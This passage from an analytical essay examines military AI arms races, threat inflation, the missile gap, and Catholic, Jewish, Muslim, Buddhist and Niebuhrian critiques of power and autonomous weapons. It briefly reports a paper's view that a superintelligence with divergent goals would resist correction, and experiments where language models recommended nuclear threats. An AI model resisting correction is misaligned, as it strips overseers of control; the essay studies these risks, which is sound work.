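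The experiments provide almost no evidence that officers would follow a model's advice, because they did not show officers its recommendations and record what they did. Automation bias among pilots is a reason to worry, but it is indirect evidence. Unstable advice could also help an officer who already wants to make a nuclear threat to justify it. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time and its answers are independent, an officer who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. The officer can then present it as the computer's advice, much as Soviet officials fed VRYAN data that confirmed their fears. Jensen and colleagues add that tools that readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal. They recommend testing each system with the instructions and documents it will have in use, because it may behave differently from the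 underlying model.

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. However, the pledges do not cover conventional weapons, and a model could still draft the options that a leader sees.

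Delegation is more likely in conventional operations. The blog post *It's so over* reproduces an essay in which Payne expects AI to enter combat decisions "lower down the escalation ladder", and Hegseth's Agent Network project is a step in that direction. The crisis experiments mostly cast the model as a national leader or a leader's adviser, so they offer little evidence about how a model would advise the captain of a patrol boat on whether to fire a warning shot.

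## Strategic necessity, and the charge that the threat is exaggerated

Supporters of a build-up often say that their country has no real choice. Their argument runs like this:

1. The capability will decide future wars.
2. Rivals will build it whatever our country does.
3. Our country cannot trust them to stop, even if they promise to.
4. It would be intolerable for a rival to have it while we do not.
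5. Our country must therefore build it.

This argument applies even if the rival is not hostile, because a peaceful government with a decisive weapon might change its mind or lose power to a less peaceful one.

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commission wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said "it's either: we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Palmer Luckey, who argues for AI weapons as a deterrent, also assumes that Russia and China are already building them.

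The technology investor and film-maker Charles Ferguson makes this case more fully in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026). He argues that no human staff could manage hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, and that only software can react fast enough to stop 10,000 attacking drones. Uncrewed weapons can also be smaller, cheaper and far more numerous. He expects any treaty to fail because states could hide or falsify the software and training data that inspectors would need to see.

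Beijing can make the same argument. In 2017 China's State Council adopted a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, describing AI as a new focus of international competition. Chinese officials can also cite American actions and statements since then. Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that a group of allied countries develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Under his proposal, authoritarian states could accept liberal democracy in return for AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military. The Trump administration opened its 2025 AI plan by declaring a race for "global dominance". To Beijing, all this could look like a plan to keep China permanently second. Each government can therefore use the other's argument as proof that its rival will build AI whatever happens.

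### Why Ukraine's case is the strongest

Ukraine knew its rival's intentions because Russia had already invaded. Russia had also been planning to automate its forces since 2014, so Ukrainian restraint would hardly have stopped it. For Ukraine, falling behind Russia could mean occupation. When Ukraine ran short of artillery shells, it could make its own drones in large numbers.

Ferguson reports that drones now cause 70–80% of Russian casualties, and that Ukraine hit 180,000 Russian military targets in May 2026, 12% more than in April. By his figures, Russia loses 35,000 soldiers a month and recruits about 29,000, so its army shrinks by some 6,000 a month. Much of this information comes from Ukrainian commanders, who have reason to overstate their success. But even if the numbers are somewhat inflated, a smaller country is holding off a larger one largely with drones.

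It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Only about one in 200 of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance in 2024, so the country then mostly needed cheap aircraft and skilled pilots. Onboard guidance became more important as jamming spread, and software also helps find targets in satellite images and drone footage. Ferguson treats drones and AI as a single revolution, which makes the case for AI look older and better tested than it is.

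### Whether the premises hold elsewhere

The United States and China are not at war with each other, so their planners have to estimate what Ukrainians could observe.

"Decisive" can mean that a weapon wins battles or that whoever gets it first dominates for good. The evidence from Ukraine supports the first, milder claim. Even there, Ferguson thinks Ukraine is prevailing only because Russia is incompetent and has worse AI. He lists the political and organisational ability to use the technology as perhaps the most important source of military power. The security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed for OpenAI often made a similar point. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to someone sitting at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

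Lasting dominance is more speculative. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. Before its first deployment, the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would already face sensors that would otherwise have arrived fifty years after its planned retirement. Having those sensors first would matter enormously. But the scenario is an illustration, and none of the people interviewed for the paper claimed they could predict the future of AI. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts think spies would soon erase any lead.

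China's military contract notices support the claim that rivals will build drones and targeting software regardless. The claim is much weaker for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. As Transformer points out, China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will explore paths to general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba do say they are pursuing AGI, but with much less money than American companies have. Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

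China could have a secret programme, but an American who infers one from the country's drone factories is using evidence about one technology to support a claim about another.

Distrust is reasonable where a state can cheat by copying a file, but some useful steps need very little trust. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, recall that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have hurt Americans too.

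Whether a country can tolerate coming second depends on what its rival could do with the lead. A country facing invasion may have no time to catch up, but one with a second-strike capability and two oceans between it and its enemies can lose a lead in supply software, or even in combat drones, and survive to copy what worked. People who argue from strategic necessity often treat every lead as decisive.

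### Who reports the threat, and who profits

Threat inflation means presenting a rival as more capable or hostile than the evidence supports. Transformer cites a possible example from the New Yorker, which reported that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

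Defence suppliers have also gained from alarm about China. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in which he told the president that America must win "the AI War". Palantir, which also pressed for a bigger AI budget to counter China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

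Other companies have used China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race with China a "critical asset" for American AI firms. In a review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks report that critics say the cold-war story exaggerates China's capabilities and serves tech firms and defence contractors.

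The threat of losing the race to China is a poor guide to export policy, because officials and companies have used it to justify both restricting exports and expanding them. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to slow China down. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology.

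Ferguson discloses investments in Nvidia, Microsoft, six AI venture funds and many start-ups. All of these could lose value under the limits he opposes, but that does not make his figures for Ukraine false. The critics have connections too. Transformer's main funder also funded RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Transformer's article says helped to shape Biden's policy of containing China. The article draws on a paper whose authors include the article's writer, Transformer's editor and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher. Rendall and colleagues repeatedly cite that paper and Ó hÉigeartaigh's other work, so these sources should not count as independent confirmation.

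### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. In August 1958, US intelligence judged that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles ready in 1960 and 500 a year or two later. Politicians called the expected Soviet lead the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, American analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was even lower, and the United States was ahead.

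The false alarm had several sources. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength. Nikita Khrushchev added to the alarm by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. A government that exaggerates its own strength can lead rivals to overestimate the threat it poses, so analysts have reason to be cautious about treating parades and videos of drone swarms as evidence of military strength.

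The alarm affected what the United States built. In 1961 Kennedy accelerated the silo-based Minuteman missile and the submarine-launched Polaris. The country eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen, some of which would have existed anyway because development began before Kennedy took office. But Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech that with better information about Soviet plans the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. He didn't think the decision had been unreasonable given what he knew in 1961. He also said that the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to the American one.

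Satellites settled the question within four years because missile launchers are large and stay in place. Satellites cannot photograph a trained model, so a false alarm about military AI could last much longer. Drone factories are easier to check, and the alarm about drone production may prove justified.

### Whether race talk creates a race

McNamara's account suggests how acting on a mistaken belief can make it true. If Washington announces that it is racing China to AGI, Beijing has more reason to start a programme, which American officials can then cite as proof that they were right.

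In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race, which include cutting corners on safety and a higher chance of conflict. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that falling behind is not the real danger and that talk of an arms race introduces new risks.

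Ó hÉigeartaigh has since made the stronger claim, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the same claim and adds that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the belief that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world, so contract notices for Chinese military software don't refute him.

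There is some direct evidence that the rhetoric has effects in China. The American researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI plan in July 2025. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is only one remark, but it describes the mechanism exactly. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, from the consultancy Rhodium Group, describes a larger "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and Chinese retaliation feed each other.

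Controls and rhetoric are different causes, however, and Beijing might ignore a slogan but still react to losing access to chips. The prophecy has also not clearly come true. Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently. The theory explains less about ordinary military AI, since Russia and China were automating weapons before American companies began to talk about AGI.

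### Three dangers for the racer

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to superintelligence would endanger even the country that expected to win.

The United States might lose a race with China. But a country that stays out of a race can also fall behind, so this risk counts against racing only if China is not yet racing and an American sprint would make it start. The paper takes this view, so its case partly depends on the same uncertain reading of China as Ó hÉigeartaigh's.

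It might also provoke a war. States have attacked rivals they expected to become much stronger, and a country that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might feel it had to strike the data centres while it still could. Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the two powers might fight anyway.

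The paper treats losing control of the system itself as the worst danger. A superintelligence whose goals differed from its makers' would have reasons to resist correction and would plan better than they could. A race leaves less time to prevent this, diverts researchers from safety, and makes it harder for American and Chinese experts to work together. It also makes the outcome depend on the least cautious developer, because a single failure could be enough. A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss of control is, and the paper does not claim to resolve that disagreement.

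Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* partly supports him, since in it a state far behind is less inclined to gamble on a risky technology than a hostile state close behind. But his plan works only if the leader slows down, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. It also assumes that China would watch the lead grow without attacking. Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund, reportedly worth over $1.5 billion, that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres.

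Some advocates of competition share these worries. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, warns that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control, and compares the result to global Russian roulette. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang were two of its three authors, and they published it within months of Wang's advertisement. They may distinguish between winning with ordinary AI and racing to superintelligence, but that distinction is missing from a slogan about "the AI War".

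None of the three dangers is a reason for Ukraine to stop building guided drones, and a drone that misses its target does not create a risk of AI takeover.

### The cost of being wrong

Defenders of the necessity argument reply that the rival's programmes are visible and that underestimating them would be worse than building too much. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8–15 million drones in 2026, while the Pentagon hopes to reach 300,000 by 2027. His Chinese figure links to a page of statistics on DJI, which mainly makes civilian drones, so it reflects China's manufacturing capacity rather than its arsenal. Those factories could switch to making weapons in a war, though, and Ukraine has shown that a civilian drone can be turned into a weapon with little modification.

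American intelligence has also underestimated threats. In September 1949 the CIA still thought the Soviet Union would most likely get its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, although the Soviets had tested one in August. In the mid-1960s, after the embarrassment of the missile gap, American forecasts underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would build, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

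An example with invented figures shows what the reply depends on. Suppose a state loses 10 units by building a weapon and 100 if only its rival has the weapon. If both have it, each loses a further 20 through accidents and tension. Let *p* be the chance that the rival builds the weapon if our state holds back, and *q* the chance that the rival builds it if our state does too. Our state's expected loss is then 100*p* if it holds back and 10 + 20*q* if it builds.

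| Situation | *p* | *q* | Cost of building | Cost of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is certain to build | 100% | 100% | 30 | 100 |
| The rival will probably build anyway | 60% | 80% | 26 | 60 |
| The rival will build mainly if provoked | 10% | 80% | 26 | 10 |
| The alarm is false, and the rival ignores our choice | 5% | 5% | 11 | 5 |

If our state's choice doesn't influence the rival, *p* and *q* are equal, and building is the better choice whenever the rival has more than a one in eight chance of building. A government can therefore greatly overestimate the chance that its rival will build and still be right to build, which makes the reply persuasive. If an American build-up would raise the chance of a Chinese one to 80%, however, building is the better choice only when *p* is above 26%. The gap between *p* and *q* measures how far a race can be self-fulfilling. But *q*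 could also be lower than *p*, if a show of strength convinced the rival that competing was hopeless.

The loss from coming second matters at least as much. If our state could copy the weapon within months, so that facing it without one of its own meant a loss of 30 instead of 100, building first would never lead to a smaller loss than waiting unless it discouraged the rival.

Superintelligence adds the risk of a disaster that harms everyone. Suppose that two competing programmes create an extra risk of a catastrophe in which each side loses 1,000. In the case where the rival will probably build anyway, holding back becomes the better choice once that risk is just over 4%. In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, the risk is 15% when the winner has raced, which would raise the loss from building from 26 to 146. People who estimate the risk at 0.1% will want to build. For drones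 the shared risk is close to zero, so the calculation depends on *p*, *q* and the loss from coming second.

### From some military AI to a particular system

Even where the argument from strategic necessity succeeds, it shows only that a state needs a way to counter a particular threat. Ferguson's point about reaction times is a good case for software that shoots down incoming drones without waiting for a person. It gives little support to software that selects people as targets, because soldiers on foot move much more slowly than missiles. An opponent's drone swarm may also be easier to stop with nets, jamming or cheap interceptors than with another swarm.

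Dropping a safeguard needs a separate justification. If the rival already has the weapon, having it too spares our state 80 units of loss. If skipping a test raises the chance of fielding the weapon in time by two percentage points, the expected gain is 1.6 units. If skipping it also raises the chance of a failure in the field by ten points, and such a failure does 20 units of harm, the expected loss is 2 units, so the state should keep the test. Dropping it would be justified if the chance of fielding the weapon in time rose by five points instead, for an expected gain of 4 units. Hegseth's instruction to treat slowness as the greater risk decides this comparison in advance for every weapon and test.

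Ukraine has better reasons to hurry than anyone else building military AI. It still tests guidance modules, as its September trial shows, although urgency made that trial shorter.

Some safeguards have almost nothing to do with military competition with a rival. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and the military doesn't need such surveillance to shoot down Chinese drones, however many there are. The company's refusal to allow Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons is more relevant to that competition. To show that this limit had to be removed, the Pentagon would need to identify a mission that a fully autonomous weapon could perform and a supervised one could not, and provide evidence that Claude was reliable enough to perform it.

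## Pride, status and domination in religious and ethical critiques

A government may want a weapon it does not need because owning it would raise the country's status. Religious critics call this wish pride. Pope Leo XIV gives the fullest recent version of their case in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical released on 25 May 2026. Encyclicals are among the highest forms of teaching in the Catholic Church, and he addressed this one to everyone "of goodwill" as well as to Catholics.

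### Babel and the culture of power

Leo contrasts two biblical building projects. In Genesis, the people of Babel build a tower to reach the heavens and end up divided and unable to understand one another. In the Book of Nehemiah, exiles return to a ruined Jerusalem, and each family rebuilds a section of the wall. Leo sees the tower as a work of pride and the wall as a work of shared responsibility, and he wants people to develop AI with that same sense of shared responsibility.

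In Leo's reading, the builders of Babel wanted "above all" to make a name for themselves, but they also feared being scattered and wanted stability and power. Leo holds up the story of Nehemiah's wall as a model, but the wall was also a fortification, and the biblical chapters he cites describe a small-scale security dilemma. The builders kept weapons at hand because their neighbours threatened to attack, and one of those neighbours, Sanballat, passed on a rumour that the wall was preparation for a revolt.

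In the encyclical's fifth chapter, Leo XIV describes a "culture of power" in which the ability to dominate determines what governments do. He thinks it grows when people treat war as normal, pursue ever greater military strength, exploit the weakness of international institutions and insist that there is no alternative. He sees a modern Babel in the clash between powers that want to keep their supremacy and powers that want to seize it. He names no government, but the description would fit both the United States' declared race for "global dominance" and China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

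Leo also blames politicians who cultivate fear of an enemy and the arms market, which he says has become an independent force behind military decisions. His account therefore includes all three of Thucydides' motives: fear, honour and interest. This makes it more realistic than blaming vanity alone, but less useful for deciding what to do first, because each motive needs a different remedy.

Leo attacks a "false realism" based on the idea that war is an inevitable part of human nature, so it would be irresponsible not to prepare for it. This criticism does not refute the argument from strategic necessity, which requires only that war is possible. Leo's "healthy realism" is closer to Jervis's view than his language suggests. He begins by identifying interests, fears and constraints, and he looks for "verifiable guarantees", which would be unnecessary if goodwill were enough. But he gives little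 guidance to a state whose nuclear-armed rival refuses to negotiate.

At the encyclical's presentation, Leo said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and compared this to the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament, according to Arms Control Today's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026). In the encyclical, disarming AI means freeing it from an "armed" competition that is economic and intellectual as well as military, breaking monopolies, and opening the technology to public debate. Inspectors who can count warheads have no way to measure whether a country has given up a competitive mentality.

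*Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports a later remark that is easier to apply. Leo wrote on 30 October that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control. This is almost the reverse of Hegseth's instruction that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

### Other traditions

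Jewish interpreters found indifference to human life as well as arrogance in the story of Babel. *Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer*, an early medieval collection, relates that when a worker fell from the tower nobody paid attention, but when a brick fell the builders sat down and wept. In the Qur'an, Iblis, the devil, refuses God's command to bow before Adam because, he says, "I am better than he." His offence is claiming a higher rank than Adam, who had done nothing to threaten him.

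These stories are not policies on military AI, and neither Judaism nor Islam has a single authority that could issue one. Jewish and Muslim representatives did sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles promoted by the Vatican, in January 2023. Leaders from Buddhism and other Asian religions signed it in Hiroshima in 2024. The Rome Call is about AI in general, so signing it does not indicate a view on any particular weapon. The World Council of Churches, whose members are mainly Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox, has gone further and supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

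Buddhists traditionally trace suffering to the "three poisons" of greed, hatred and delusion. The American philosopher David Loy argues that modern institutions can embody them, with greed in the economy, hatred in militarism and delusion in the media. On this view, a build-up can continue even if nobody in charge is especially proud. For example, an analyst may exaggerate a threat, a contractor may sell weapons to counter it, and an officer may plan for the worst, all as part of their ordinary jobs. The explanation fits the missile gap well, which arose from a combination of Soviet boasting, an air force that stood to gain, and bad information. But it is so broad that it would fit almost any build-up, including a justified one.

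Religion can also be a source of this pride. Russia's Orthodox Church has called the invasion of Ukraine a "holy war", and Hegseth has invoked his Christian faith to justify the war with Iran, according to AP's *Pope says 'there is no such thing as a holy war'*. Buddhist monks have supported military campaigns in Sri Lanka and Myanmar.

### Niebuhr's reply

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian, agreed that pride drives nations but concluded that they have to balance one another's power. His reason, given in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), was that groups are more selfish than the people in them. Even a soldier's unselfish sacrifice for his country serves the country's selfish aims. Niebuhr thought preaching could change individuals, but he doubted that it would ever persuade a nation to give up its advantages. He had once been a pacifist, but he came to support fighting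 Nazi Germany.

In *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, Niebuhr also questioned whether pride and fear are separate motives. He argued that people seek power partly because they feel insecure, and that gaining it gives them more to lose. A great power may therefore be both the proudest state in the world and one of the most anxious. If he was right, it will often be a mistake to explain a government's actions by fear or pride alone.

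Niebuhr's argument supports Ukraine's drones and could support an American counterweight to China, but it does not support dominance, because no one balances a nation that can overrule everyone else. Niebuhr also thought nations were most dangerous when they were sure of their own innocence, as Acheson was about NATO in 1949. A government that accepted this would keep officials who could stop its own weapons programmes. Hegseth instead created a board to waive internal requirements.

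Leo and Niebuhr differ mainly over how much nations can change. Leo points to the abolition of slavery and the founding of the United Nations as moral progress that once seemed unlikely. A follower of Niebuhr could answer that armies helped bring about both.

### How to recognise a status motive

Political scientists study a similar motive, the desire for status, but do not treat it as a sin. In *Fighting for Status* (2017), Jonathan Renshon estimated countries' standing from the diplomats they sent one another. He found that countries with less standing than their power would suggest were more likely to start military disputes. This is evidence that status matters in war, but it does not show that status determines which weapons a country buys.

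In *The Price of Prestige* (2018), Lilach Gilady applies the idea of conspicuous consumption to what states buy. In conspicuous consumption, people buy expensive things partly because they are expensive and others will see them. Aircraft carriers are a good example of such a purchase by a state. Thailand commissioned one in 1997, but it has spent most of its life in port and no longer carries fighter jets.

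In principle, a status motive leads to different conduct from fear:

| Situation | A frightened state | A status-seeking state |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors confirm that the rival has cut its forces | Slows down | Keeps building |
| A friendly country takes the lead | Shows little concern | Tries to overtake it |
| It can afford an effective weapon or an impressive one | Buys the effective one | Buys the impressive one |
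| Its rival offers an equal limit that inspectors can check | Accepts | Refuses if it expects to lead |

Real cases are rarely this clear. A frightened state may display its weapons too, because they can't deter rivals who don't know about them. It may reject a limit because it doubts that inspectors could check software. It may also want to match a friendly country that it no longer trusts to help.

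The last row of the table shows how pride can block an agreement that would make both sides safer. Suppose an equal limit gives each of two states 3 points for safety. Without it, each gets 1 point for safety, the leader gains 5 points for rank, and the other loses 5. A state that puts its chance of leading at *p* expects 1 + 5(2*p* − 1) without the limit, so it refuses the limit when *p* is above 70%. One refusal is enough to block the limit, so a state that is right to expect the lead can block it without overestimating its chances. If both refuse, at least one has overestimated its chances, because two states cannot both have a 70% chance of leading. "Pride" can mean a wish to be first or an inflated opinion of oneself, and between evenly matched states, the limit in this example fails only if at least one of them has both.

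By these tests, the evidence for a status motive in military AI is mixed. The Pentagon sped up both where it claimed to lead and where it feared it was behind, as would a state that wants to be first or one that thinks the technology is decisive. China may have paraded its drones to impress, to deter or both.

Much military AI is also a poor status symbol, because software is invisible and expendable drones are cheap and look like toys. Governments that mainly wanted prestige would probably prefer jets, ships and large data centres. Status therefore probably explains less about Ukraine's quadcopters than about the contest to have the world's best general-purpose model, where public rankings show who is ahead.

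Even with access to every cabinet paper, a historian might not be able to tell whether officials were seeking prestige or responding to a threat. Officials who want prestige have good reason to talk about threats, because parliaments fund defence more readily than prestige, and these officials may also believe the threats are real.

A threat motivated by pride can still be real. Kaiser Wilhelm II's love of naval prestige helped to produce Germany's fleet before 1914, but the fleet could have cut off Britain's food, so British planners had to prepare for it whatever his motive. The motive matters more for the remedy, because a rival that wants recognition might settle for a leading role in negotiations, which would cost less than an arsenal.

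### Rivalry among executives

Critics accuse technology executives of the same vice. Arms Control Today contrasts Leo's view of human beings with that of AI leaders such as Elon Musk, who has described humanity as a "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that starts a larger one.

Emails released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI offer some direct evidence about motives. Musk helped found the company in 2015, partly because he feared what Google's DeepMind might do with powerful AI. In 2017 two of his co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told him that they too feared an AI dictatorship, and that the control he was demanding could let him become the dictator. Musk could reasonably say he was protecting the world from a rival, but his colleagues thought he wanted to be in charge.

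The emails are about general AI, not weapons, and they came out in a lawsuit between former partners. Replacing the executives might also change little, because even a modest chief executive would need investors and customers and would face competitors who released their models first. Personal rivalry probably matters most in close decisions, such as whether to delay a release by a month.

### Leo's conditions for AI in war

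Critics also judge the weapons themselves, because a weapon built out of fear can be as objectionable as one built out of pride. Leo XIV holds that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to an artificial system. He wants identifiable people, from the designers to the users, to answer for each attack. He also holds that speed must not be the overriding aim, that weapons must not confuse civilians with combatants, and that investigators must be able to reconstruct how a decision was made.

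Much of this builds on *Antiqua et Nova*, a 2025 note on AI by two Vatican offices. Leo cites its argument that easily deployed autonomous weapons make war more "feasible" and so conflict with the principle that force should be a last resort.

Leo's conditions are stricter than American policy, which lets an officer deploy a weapon that then selects targets by itself. His wording seems to forbid that when the target is a person. It leaves more room for software that shoots down incoming drones, since destroying an uncrewed aircraft usually kills nobody. National Catholic Reporter suggests that Leo may have had Ukraine's interceptor drones in mind when he wrote that AI can help protect civilians.

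Making time for moral judgment may require fewer officers than it seems. The United States struck about 342 targets a day in the first weeks of its war with Iran. If an officer spent ten minutes reviewing each one, the work would take 57 hours a day, which eight officers could cover in eight-hour shifts. Difficult targets may need longer, but even an hour for each target would require only 43 officers. Review would be much harder to staff in the war that Ferguson expects, where 100,000 weapons a day would require more than 2,000 officers at ten minutes each.

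Leo also supports "allowing AI models to establish appropriate boundaries", which is close to endorsing the kind of refusal the Pentagon feared from Claude. But he objects just as firmly to a few companies choosing the morality of everyone's machines, so he does not simply side with Anthropic. He wants the public to debate those boundaries, and neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic offered such a debate in their contract talks.

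### Whether just war theory is outdated

Just war theory sets moral conditions for going to war and for conduct in it. A government needs a just cause, legitimate authority and a reasonable chance of success, and must have tried peaceful means first. The expected harm must be proportionate, and soldiers may not target civilians. Leo XIV wrote that the theory has "all too often" been used to justify any kind of war and "is now outdated", although he kept the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense".

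Lawler (2026), in *No, the just-war tradition is not ‘outdated’*, found Leo's sentence dismaying but noted that Pope Francis had made a similar argument. He also noted that Pius XII said in 1948 that the theory of war as a proportionate way to settle international conflicts was out of date.

Pope Leo's complaint that governments abuse just war theory does not show that the theory is wrong. In *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, the moral theologian Winright (2026) repeats a reply that the Jesuit John Courtney Murray made about the Second World War, that people also break the Ten Commandments but are still bound by them. Winright adds that Leo applies the theory's tests to AI when he writes about last resort and the protection of civilians.

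On 6 June Leo gave another reason, saying that the theory comes from centuries when people "couldn't imagine the weapons" of today, according to WNYC's *Pope Leo says war with Iran is not a 'just war'*. The point is strong for nuclear war, where it is hard to see how the harm could be proportionate to any aim, but weaker for a guided drone, which may destroy one vehicle where artillery would have destroyed a street.

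Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington defended Leo after 178 cardinals discussed the encyclical in June. In an interview for Catholic News Service's *Cardinals describe candid discussions on war, synodality at Pope Leo's consistory*, he said that "basically no war is just", but that military force is sometimes morally legitimate. He argued that governments had turned a strict set of conditions for just war into a flexible one. The philosopher Edward Feser reads Leo more narrowly. In a passage quoted in Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?*, he argues that Leo rejected only uses of just war theory that permit war for purposes other than strict defence.

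If Feser is right, the dispute is largely about the name "just war theory", but the name has some practical value. The Week's *Is the Catholic Church’s just-war theory obsolete?* points out that the theory has shaped teaching at military academies and the development of human-rights law. An officer who objects to a target can appeal to proportionality and be understood. The officer would find it much harder to base an objection on "the civilization of love", Leo's name for what he wants instead of the culture of power.

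Leo cites Francis's warning against using the theory to justify "preventive" attacks. A strike on a rival's data centres to stop it from building superintelligence would be such an attack, even if the fear behind it were sincere.

### Dignity and responsibility

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity, even if the attack is lawful and accurate. In a paper for the Geneva talks, the Holy See argued that machines can only calculate, while moral judgment requires conscience and recognition of others as people (Daniel Payne, in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*). Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, made a secular version of the argument in 2013, warning that war without reflection is "mechanical slaughter".

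The usual reply is that war was impersonal long before AI. An artillery crew firing at a map reference does not recognise anyone as a person, and a landmine cannot reflect. If dignity rules out autonomous weapons for this reason, it may also rule out much of modern warfare. Most governments would reject that conclusion, though Leo might accept it.

Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that the artillery crew could refuse to fire, or stop when it learned that the target was a school. An autonomous weapon removes that last chance of mercy, at least after launch. A long-range missile in flight also removes it, which makes the difference smaller. The argument is most persuasive against weapons that search for people over hours or days, because much can change after the last human decision.

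In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody may be properly to blame when a sufficiently autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not predict the choice, and punishing a machine is pointless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

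A commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it will attack may still be to blame. A man who fires a rifle into a dark building is to blame for whoever he hits, because he fired without being able to see. The Talmud discusses a similar question. Normally, a person who sends an agent to do wrong can say that the agent should have refused. According to one explanation, this defense applies only when the agent has a choice, so it does not protect the owner of a courtyard that "acquires" stolen goods for him, since the courtyard has none. Applying this principle to weapons is an extrapolation, but it would leave the blame with whoever sent them.

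Law can therefore assign responsibility if governments want it to. This is difficult in practice because a large system has many contributors. If ten people each made a small error, some in data or testing and others in purchasing or deployment, a court might find that none was negligent enough to convict. The traceable chain of decisions that Leo demands would help, but secrecy would often keep the records from victims and their lawyers.

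### Easier wars and more accurate ones

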